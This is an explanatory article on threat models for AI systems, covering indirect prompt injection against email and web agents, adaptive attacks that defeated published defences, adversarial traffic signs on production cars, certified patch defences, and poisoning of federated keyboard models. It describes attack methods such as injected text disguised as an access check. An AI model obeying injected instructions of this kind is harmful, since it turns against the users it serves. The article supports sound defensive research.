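# Threat models for specific AI systems and how they are used to test defences

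## What a threat model is and how it can test a defence

A threat model is a statement of what a system must protect, from whom, and what that attacker wants, knows and can do. Software engineers have written threat models since the 1990s, mostly at the design stage, when weaknesses are easier to remove. Threat models for machine learning also have to cover the training data, because a trained model learns its behaviour from data rather than having it specified in code. Anyone who can influence the data may be able to change the model's behaviour without touching the code.

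A threat model covers one target system, meaning a particular AI system in a particular deployment. A language model that answers questions on a public website and the same model reading a company's mail are two target systems, with different assets to protect and different potential attackers.

A threat model can also serve as the plan for testing a defence, which is any measure meant to stop an attack or limit its damage. Validation means testing whether a defence keeps a stated property against the attacker the threat model describes. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a report from the EU research project SPATIAL, lists validation as one part of a threat model. The other parts are the system's description, the parties who can interact with it, the assumptions about how it works, the threats, the vulnerabilities and the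 defences. The report recommends that a threat model's owners revise it after every security incident, new feature or change of architecture.

### Assets, boundaries and adversaries

If an assistant reads a user's email and can send replies, its assets (the things it must protect) include the messages, the address book and any passwords that pass through the inbox. Correct behaviour is also an asset, since an assistant that sends the wrong reply can do harm without leaking anything. In machine learning, the same asset can also be in more than one place. As Marchal and colleagues point out, information in the training data becomes embedded in the model and then in its predictions, so an organisation can encrypt its dataset, secure the storage and still leak the contents through the model's answers.

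A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The email assistant has a weak one wherever a stranger's message enters the text that the model reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to the way current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. An attacker can therefore write instructions into an email and hope the model follows them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

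Training also creates boundaries. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* for Microsoft's security reviews. They advise engineers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its supplier. In one of their examples, attackers break into a reputable website and change the oil-futures prices that a company collects from it. The company unknowingly trains on the altered prices, even though nobody has attacked its own network.

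The standard vocabulary for describing the adversary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. The goals are to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or extract private information. For generative AI they add misuse, which means getting round the restrictions on harmful output.

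One list of attacker capabilities for predictive models has six entries. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth entry, "label limit", covers whether someone who slips examples into the training set can also choose their labels. Testers use these capabilities to decide which attacks to include. A backdoor attack, for instance, usually plants a hidden trigger during training and presents it later in an input, so the attacker needs control at both stages. Testers can leave this attack out if their threat model allows the attacker only to send queries.

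The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, architecture and settings, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and use the system as any customer would. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify the white-box assumption as a way to test against the worst case.

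### STRIDE, attack trees and LINDDUN

Engineers usually start from an existing list of threats. STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat, each of which breaks a particular security property. Spoofing an identity breaks authentication, and tampering with data breaks integrity. Repudiation means that a user can deny having done something because the system kept no proof. Information disclosure breaks confidentiality, denial of service breaks availability, and elevation of privilege lets someone do what their permissions forbid. An analyst goes through the system part by part and asks which of the six could happen there. Machine-learning attacks fit these categories loosely. Marshall and colleagues, for example, liken a crafted input that forces a chosen misclassification to elevation of privilege, since the attacker now controls the model. But the category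 alone doesn't show an analyst how to craft such an input.

Attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, put the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches beneath. The attacker needs only one branch at an "or" node but all of them at an "and" node. To steal mail through the assistant, an attacker might have to get a message into the inbox, get the model to follow it, and get the outgoing mail past a confirmation screen. Suppose the chances are 90%, 20% and 10%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The whole path then works 1.8% of the time, and the analyst can see that improving the spam filter would help less than keeping the confirmation screen. Analysts can instead estimate what each step would cost the attacker, adding the costs at "and" nodes and taking the cheapest branch at "or" nodes. Either way, the result depends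 on the accuracy of the estimates for each step, which are difficult to make for a new kind of agent such as OpenClaw.

LINDDUN is roughly the privacy equivalent of STRIDE, which covers security. Its seven letters stand for linking records to one another, identifying a person, non-repudiation, detecting that a record about someone exists, disclosure of data, unawareness (people do not know what happens to their data) and non-compliance with rules. Non-repudiation means that a person cannot deny having done something. LINDDUN counts this as a threat because proof of what a whistleblower did can put them in danger, whereas STRIDE counts the lack of proof as the threat because, for example, a bank needs to show that a customer ordered a transfer.

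LINDDUN follows data as it moves through a system, but a trained model can leak data without any record moving. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) names the attacks LINDDUN overlooks: membership inference, which reveals whether a person's record was in the training set; model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive features, such as a face, from the model's output; and training-data extraction, which recovers whole records. The paper's tool adds a second catalogue to LINDDUN's, compiled from about 30 sources on attacks against models. For each data flow in a system, it retrieves the seven most relevant entries and has a language model write up the threats. For one flow in a face-recognition system, involving stored numerical summaries of faces, the LINDDUN catalogue produced the threat of unencrypted transfer and the new one produced model inversion. The tool classed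 both as disclosure of data, so LINDDUN already had a category for model inversion but nothing to prompt an analyst to consider it.

The quality of the resulting lists is harder to judge because Savaliya and colleagues had no expert-checked list of threats for their two test systems, the face-recognition system and a self-driving car. They instead measured how far two language models agreed, though both models could be wrong even where they agreed. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.75 for the face-recognition system and 0.69 for the self-driving car.

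### From a catalogue to one deployment

A catalogue lists what has happened to other systems. Whether it matters for a particular system depends on who can access which parts of it, and general methods leave the analyst to work that out. Marchal and colleagues complain that such methods have "low practical value if not used by experienced security experts". For example, an analyst who does not know that models can leak training data will reach "information disclosure" on the STRIDE list and check only the database permissions. Few people have the necessary knowledge of both security and machine learning.

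The SPATIAL report tries to narrow the gap by examining common ways of training and running a model and asking which parties have access to which assets in each. The threat from poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data or training updates, depends on the arrangement. Where one organisation gathers all the data centrally, a malicious data source can corrupt only the data it contributes, but a malicious storage platform is a bigger threat because it can alter the entire dataset. In federated learning, there is no central dataset. Users' devices train copies of the model on their own data and send the updated copies to a server, which combines them. A single compromised device can send an update designed to overwrite everyone else's contribution. The server could also be an attacker, because it can try to reconstruct a user's data from that user's update.

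Where the model runs also affects what an attacker can do. If it runs on a company's server, an attacker sees only its answers, and the company can make attacks harder by returning only a label instead of a full set of probabilities. If it runs on customers' own machines, an attacker can study the internals of a copy for as long as they like. This is serious for malware detection, because a file that evades the attacker's copy will also evade everyone else's. Marchal and colleagues conclude that no architecture is best for security overall.

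They turn the analysis into requirements graded "must" or "should". Training data must keep its integrity between its source and the training platform. As few parties as possible should be involved in training, but this conflicts with federated learning, which deliberately involves many parties and benefits privacy. Somebody has to weigh that benefit against the risk of involving more parties for each product. The architecture also doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because they say it depends on the application.

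The SPATIAL requirements also state that models must be resilient against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to cause a wrong output. This is fine as a statement of intent, but a tester could not use it because it does not specify the attacker, how to measure resilience, or what result would count as failure.

### The form of a testable claim

A claim that a test could refute has more blanks to fill in:

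> Against adversary A with capability C, defence D keeps property P to level p at utility cost c.

Utility cost is the harm a defence does to legitimate use, through failed tasks, wrongful refusals, delay or added expense. For the email assistant, a team might consider attack campaigns by an outsider who knows how the filter works and can send the user 100 emails. The team might claim that in at least 99% of these campaigns, the filter keeps the assistant from mailing anyone the user did not name, while blocking no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Each part of this claim can be disputed, and changing any part calls for a different test.

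The adversary's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an attacker who can put text into an email, file or database cell but cannot see the user's request or the model's weights. This attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action while the user's task appears to finish normally. An attack that the user notices at once is therefore weaker, and the tester has to examine what the agent tells the user as well as what it does. If the goal did not include concealment, a log of the agent's actions would be enough.

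An attacker's capabilities include how many attempts they get and what feedback they receive. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker controls part of a webpage and may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds, with feedback that can include the defence's explanations of its decisions. Ten rounds is a modest limit, and a defence that withstands them may still fail against an attacker who gets a thousand. An attacker who never sees the explanations would presumably need more rounds to make the same progress.

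The same defence can also perform very differently in another setting, so whether a model resists prompt injection depends on where it is used. The news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a restricted coding environment with no added defences, a prompt injection failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added defences.

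Losing some properties would do more harm than losing others. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, was 57%, but results varied widely between tasks. Data theft seldom worked but would be serious when it did, while getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was serious and often worked. A team concerned about malicious scripts should make its claim about that task specifically.

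The level p can be a rate or an absolute, which is far harder to meet. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so a claim that no attack works would have been false for all 13. A claim about rates could still have distinguished the models, because they differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

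Almost any defence can pass a test that ignores how much it reduces the system's usefulness. For example, an assistant that ignores all email is immune to injected email. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives a less extreme case. It studies membership inference from a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a language model reads. One defence prunes rare tokens from the vocabulary. Its effect is measured by the attack's AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a true member of the training data above a non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Moderate pruning left the best attack with an AUC of 0.761. Stronger pruning lowered this to about 0.591, but only by removing some 115,000 tokens.

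### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Changing what the attacker knows about the defence has overturned more published results than changing any other term of the threat model. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance and not tailored to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. Most developers of defences for language models have relied on static tests, which are easy to run and repeat.

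Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how little such tests can establish. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Each attack repeatedly generates candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The candidates can come from a language model, an optimisation algorithm or a person. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

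Spotlighting is a defence that uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. Stock attacks from AgentDojo, a public suite of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but an adaptive search for attacks exceeded 95% against both. One successful text presented the malicious steps as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack and may even help it, because the injected steps now look like part of the task. Defences for image classifiers had already been failing in the same way for a decade.

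The assumption that the attacker knows the defence goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. It is hard to keep a design secret because documents leak, staff change jobs, and anyone can buy a product and probe it. A stolen key is also easier to replace than a stolen design. Nasr and colleagues add that tests should make this assumption so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the particular attacker.

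Most real attackers surely put in less effort than this and know less, so a 95% success rate in an adaptive test does not predict what users will face in the near term. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and say that they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. Still, attackers may need less inside knowledge than this comparison suggests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, using one set of office tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the new ones. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they were not designed for.

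Attackers described as "adaptive" also vary widely in how much effort they make. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests layered defences for systems that look up documents before answering, describes its own attacker as adaptive but minimal, because it mainly leaves out a string that the defence looks for. The paper says that a defence that fails this test "has been beaten by someone who read the specification". Passing shows only that the defence can withstand the mildest form of the attack.

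Testing a defence only with automatically generated attacks can also make it look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates adaptive injections by machine, and on some defences they did worse than AgentDojo's standard injection, which directly orders the malicious task. Usually the defence was weak and the subtler wording made the order less effective. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so a tester should report the highest success rate across all the attacks tried. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does this for several defences and finds adaptive rates of up to 50% where the static rates were low. Its adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, chosen for their vulnerability because running every attack on every case cost too much, so the 50% figure does not apply to ordinary tasks.

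### One attempt and a hundred

Most published rates are for a single attempt, and attackers seldom stop at one. If an attack succeeds with probability q on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1% and n is 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will therefore more likely than not let through an attacker who tries 100 times. To keep the risk over 100 tries to 1%, the defence would have to reduce the success rate per try to about one in ten thousand. The formula also shows that even zero successes in 200 independent tries are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% per try.

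Real results depart from the assumption that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for Anthropic's late-2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, close to the reported rate, but 99% for a hundred, far above it. When CAISI repeated each of its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts at 57% would have made success almost certain.

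The likely reason is that the attack succeeds almost every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others, and repeating it on a resistant task gains the attacker little. If repeated attacks eventually succeeded on four tasks out of five and never on the fifth, the average would also be 80%. The curve of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ flattens as q rises, so putting an average rate into the formula gives a higher answer than applying it to each case and averaging the results. If the system always responds to the same input in the same way, repeating the attack adds nothing after the first try.

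Attempts are also not independent when an attacker reads each refusal and uses it to rewrite the next message, and later attempts may then succeed more often than the first. A defender can lower the attacker's chances by suspending an account after five suspicious messages, provided that the attacker cannot open another account. A tester who wants a figure for 100 attempts therefore has to run 100 attempts, under the threat model's rules on feedback and lockout.

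## Traffic-sign recognition in cars

Many cars read stop signs and speed limits through a forward-facing camera. A neural network finds each sign in the picture and identifies its type, and the car shows the result to the driver or acts on it, for example by braking. The main asset to protect is correct behaviour, which an attacker can disrupt by hiding or altering a real sign, or by making the network detect a sign where there is none.

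Researchers have proposed many defences for image classifiers, but they tested most of them against attackers very different from someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign.

### The attacker who changes every pixel a little

Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, y its correct label, and C(x) the label that a classifier gives it. The attacker looks for a second image x′ such that

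C(x′) ≠ y and maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

The second condition limits how much the attacker may change each pixel's value, but the attacker may change every pixel. A common limit is ε = 0.031, or 8 steps on the usual 256-step scale, and to a person the original and altered images look the same. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this limit for most of the defences they tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

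This attacker usually has white-box knowledge. Carlini and Wagner (2016) defend that assumption in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, arguing that someone who can only send queries can train a substitute model, attack it and reuse the result on the original. To find x′, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error. They move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, reduce any change larger than ε to ε, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

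The ε limit suits benchmarks because it needs no human judge and lets researchers compare any two defences by a single number, but it is a poor model of attacks on road signs. An attacker at the roadside can change the sign but not the background or each pixel of the camera's image. The changes have to survive printing and still work as the approaching car films the sign repeatedly, at different distances and angles and in varying light. However, the changes can be visible, since drivers pass scuffed and stickered signs every day. The road attacker is therefore weaker than the ε attacker in some ways and stronger in others, so a defence's accuracy against one can't be converted into its accuracy against the other.

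### Defences that passed and then failed

Most of these defences eventually failed, even against the attacker they were built for. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that defensive distillation, an early example, cut the attack success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that it also stopped a second existing attack. Both papers used static tests. The same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that a slightly modified standard attack broke the defence.

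The older attacks had failed because they relied on the classifier's probabilities, which distillation makes insensitive to small changes in the image. A classifier computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with a step called softmax. During training, distillation divides every score by a constant T before the softmax, so the network learns to produce larger scores to compensate. The division stops when training ends, but the scores stay large. Suppose T is 100 and the right class leads the runner-up by 5 after the division. In use the lead is 500, which gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, and a computer working at ordinary precision rounds that to zero. Changing a pixel slightly then has no measurable effect on the probabilities, so an attack that relies on them cannot determine which way to change the image.

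Carlini and Wagner's attack shrank the scores again by dividing them all by the same number. This doesn't change which score is largest, so the network gives the same labels, but it restores the gradient. With two other minor changes, the attack forced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In August Carlini and Wagner followed with three stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, showing that distillation had made the network's errors harder to find without removing them.

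By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences against gradient attacks, but many defences still worked by disrupting the gradient, often unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or useless. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within each original paper's threat model.

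One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Each step is then only roughly right, but that is enough over many steps. At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell from the 50% reported in the original paper to 0%.

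In the original results, a version of thermometer encoding with extra training kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against images crafted on a different model. An attacker with more knowledge should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been weak. The better attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights θ to solve

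min_θ E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where L measures the network's error and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack itself, and the outer minimum trains the network on whatever the attack finds. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either defence, but the claims were modest. The better-known one kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs at ε = 0.031.

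Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but selection is unlikely to explain why every one failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

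### Tests on production cars

Researchers had repeatedly overrated their defences in laboratory tests. When they tested attacks on real cars, they found that they had also overrated many of the attacks.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first result on a real car. Its printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, although the researchers had only black-box access. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, researchers considered five cars and tested four, identified in the results only as C1 to C4. They tried three attacks from the academic literature, in 30 combinations of attack and target. Twenty-eight combinations failed and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with the 51.6% reported in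 earlier work.

The 6.67% figure is an average of 100% for the two vulnerable combinations and zero for the others, so it does not describe the risk to any driver. A carmaker could therefore base a claim on these tests only for one car and one kind of sign at a time.

A likely reason for the low overall rate is that commercial systems commonly store each sign they detect, along with its position, and keep it as the car drives on, even if the camera loses sight of the sign. Carmakers presumably added this so that a passing lorry wouldn't erase a speed limit. Because of this storage, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must prevent detection every time the camera captures it, whereas a single false detection may be enough to make the system register a sign that isn't there. The study therefore defines separate measures of system-level success for hiding and appearing attacks.

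If the camera gets n independent looks and an attack works on each with probability q, a hiding attack, which must work every time, succeeds with probability qⁿ. An appearing attack, which needs to work only once, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over ten looks, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds on only 35% of approaches, while one that plants a sign 10% of the time succeeds on 65%. Successive frames look much alike, so real looks are far from independent, but an attacker who plants signs still has the advantage.

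A later attack of this kind succeeded far more often on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that networks classify as a stop sign or speed limit. An attacker can put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. Ma and colleagues optimised the pictures on models whose internals they knew, then tested them on the commercial systems of two leading car brands without knowing how those systems worked internally. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in these tests, which covered two types of sign and several positions, with ten passes per scenario. Its average success rate was 83.3% in a broader set of physical tests that varied distance, angle,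 light and sign type.

The 97% and 6.67% figures are compatible because Ma and colleagues tested fewer systems and used pictures designed to transfer between models. A system's memory should also help their attack rather than hinder it. A threat model that covered only tampering with existing signs would have left out their attack.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

All these rates describe the recognition system's output, but the driver cares about what the car does. A car can stop at a sign that its detector misses in most frames.

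Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool a stop-sign detector also make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed full-size signs carrying published attacks and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They fed the detection rates into a simulator that ran the rest of a self-driving system (tracking, planning and control). The strongest of five pairings of attack and detector had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone. None of the five made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

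The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres this detector missed even a clean sign every time. The clean sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

To stop in time, the car must register the sign while it can still brake. At 30 mph it needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the other attacks, the detection rate was still 90.4% at 15 to 20 metres from the sign. The tracking software drops a sign only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row, so the car kept tracking the sign and stopped.

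Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle. They excluded distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector could not yet recognise the sign, and weighted the sign sizes at the remaining distances by how many frames show each size. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. With the YOLO v5 detector at 35 mph, it rose from 0% to 100%, while the success rate against the detector alone, averaged over all speeds and distances, rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. Like distillation, the rest of the vehicle had defended against attacks that did not account for it, but failed once the attacker adapted.

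The difference between an attack's effect on the detector and its effect on the vehicle also depends on the object. With patterned T-shirts that hide pedestrians, the unmodified attack already led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%. For false signs, Ma and colleagues found that their pictures triggered an unnecessary emergency stop in every simulated run, while the older attacks they tested for comparison never did.

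Measuring such effects requires a closed-loop test, in which each decision by the car changes what its camera records next. *AD²* (2026) contrasts this with open-loop testing on recorded drives, where a wrong decision has no consequences. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that produce written reasoning, found in closed-loop tests that an attack sometimes reduced a particular kind of incident, because it pushed the car off a course that was already leading to one. A tester who counted only crashes would score this as a success for the defence.

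An attacker can also adapt the attack as the victim's car responds. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim's car and steers it by switching between displayed patches. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. Newer driving models that read text can also be attacked with written instructions. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes a simulated car that drove through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it because of a sign reading "Proceed". According to the article, hiding a stop sign has limited effect in practice because the car will still brake for cross traffic, whereas a written instruction can override that behaviour.

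### A defence with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within its threat model can change the answer for a given image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies one such defence, PatchCleanser, to German traffic signs. Its threat model lets the attacker place one square patch, covering 2.4% of the pixels, anywhere in the image and fill it with anything. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the image, the patch is equivalent to a sticker about 12 cm across.

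PatchCleanser blanks out part of the image with a square mask at each of 36 positions, chosen so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. To certify an image, a tester runs the classifier on the clean version with each mask and each pair of masks, 666 runs in all. The defence certifies the image only if the classifier is correct in every run.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image. When the first mask covers the patch, the classifier receives only clean pixels, so its answer is correct and stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. When the first mask leaves some of the patch visible, the answer may be wrong, but it changes to the correct one when the second mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser overrules the majority only for an answer that stays the same under every second mask. The correct answer passes this check and a wrong one cannot,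 so the final label is correct whether the patch causes errors in a few of the single-mask runs or most of them.

The defence certified only 4.8% of the test images when used with an ordinary classifier. Masks over the middle of a speed-limit sign hide the digits, and signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on images with the same masks applied, which raised the figure to 60.0%. The defence considerably reduces accuracy on clean signs, to 93.7% from 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without it. A disputed image can also require up to 666 runs of the network, which is a lot for a moving car.

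They also tested the defended classifier on real adversarial patches, and it was right 85.7% of the time. This was a static test, because they had optimised the patches against the undefended classifier. An adaptive attacker might push accuracy lower, but the proof guarantees at least 60.0% for these 2,000 images and this patch size.

This threat model suits the road better than the ε limit in one respect. The patch may contain anything, so the proof holds however printing, weather or distance alters its colours, provided that it still fits inside the square. But the proof covers only one patch, so it doesn't hold against two stickers at opposite edges of a sign, because no single mask hides both. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack with patches along a sign's edge, which a small square mask can't cover either. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*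 (2025) attacks sign recognition with near-infrared light, which people cannot see. The false signs of Ma and colleagues need no patch on a real sign.

The certificate also depends on the clean image and its correct label, but a car in traffic has only the image it receives, which someone may already have tampered with. *MRCert* (2026) presents what it calls the first masking defence that can certify recovery on such images after deployment.

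Saxena and colleagues tested single digital images in which the sign was already the subject, so their proof doesn't cover a patch that stops the detector from finding the sign. The 60.0% figure is a share of images and can't be applied to approaches, because a car films the same sign many times as it drives towards it. If the car stores its readings, one correctly read frame may be enough to protect it, but one misread frame may also stay in its memory.

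## Keyboard prediction trained on users' phones

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android phones, suggests the next word as a person types, completes phrases and ranks its guesses at a half-typed word. Small language models produce these suggestions and learn best from what people actually type, such as messages, notes and searches. The assets to protect are the typed text and the quality of the suggestions.

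Stickers and false road signs attack a model that somebody has already trained. A keyboard that learns from its users gives attackers an earlier opening, because anyone with a phone can take part in the training. Its threat model has two adversaries. One controls some of the phones and uses them to damage the model, and the other wants to find out what people typed. (Private text that people send to a finished model raises separate problems, which come up with WhatsApp's message summaries.)

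### How phones train a shared model

Google trained Gboard's models for years by federated learning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe the process. It runs in rounds:

1. The server picks phones that are charging and on an unmetered network, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains its copy on text that its owner has typed, then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The difference is the phone's update.
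3. The phone sends the update to the server and keeps the text.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

If θ stands for the model's parameters and Δᵢ for the update from phone i, a round with n phones amounts to

θ_new = θ_old + (1/n) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

Google's version also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. It used at least 6,500 phones per round and trained each model for 430 to 3,600 rounds. Google trains a separate model for each language and country. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

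### Phones that send harmful updates

If phones' updates are simply averaged, any one phone can change the result by any amount. Suppose 999 phones send an update of 0.01 for some parameter and one more phone sends 10,000. The average is then about 10, and the model is ruined. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) attacked rules for combining updates that were designed to be more robust. One such rule, Krum, keeps only the model closest to its neighbours. The attack raised Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. The paper's threat model allowed the attacker to control any share of the devices below half.

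Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that nobody could attack a product like Gboard on that scale. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even a quarter of them would be 250 million phones. (Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.) They set out to describe the attackers that a production system does face, along three dimensions:

- **Objective.** An attacker may want to spoil the model for everybody or only for chosen inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied the general kind, partly because a company might never notice that its model was a few points less accurate than it could have been.
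- **Knowledge.** The attacker may or may not see the current model, and may know the data on all phones or only on those they control.
- **Capability.** In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data on a phone and lets the phone compute its update honestly. In model poisoning, they break into the phone's software and write the update themselves. They may act once, before training, or keep adapting as it goes on.

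With the objective fixed and the attacker's knowledge of data limited to their own phones, eight combinations remain, and the paper dismisses six of them. For example, someone who can write updates must be able to see the model, and someone who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to. Two attackers are left. One corrupts data once without seeing the model. The other has broken into phones, watches the model and writes a new harmful update every time the server picks one of those phones.

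The paper puts the realistic share of compromised phones at no more than 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires more access. Each round should sample a small fraction of a population of at least a few thousand phones. These ranges come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not measurements, but the reasoning about cost is concrete. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of hacked phones, or slip malicious code into a popular app. They would then have to keep up with Google's frequent changes to the training software. Anyone with that much control over that many phones could make more money by stealing passwords.

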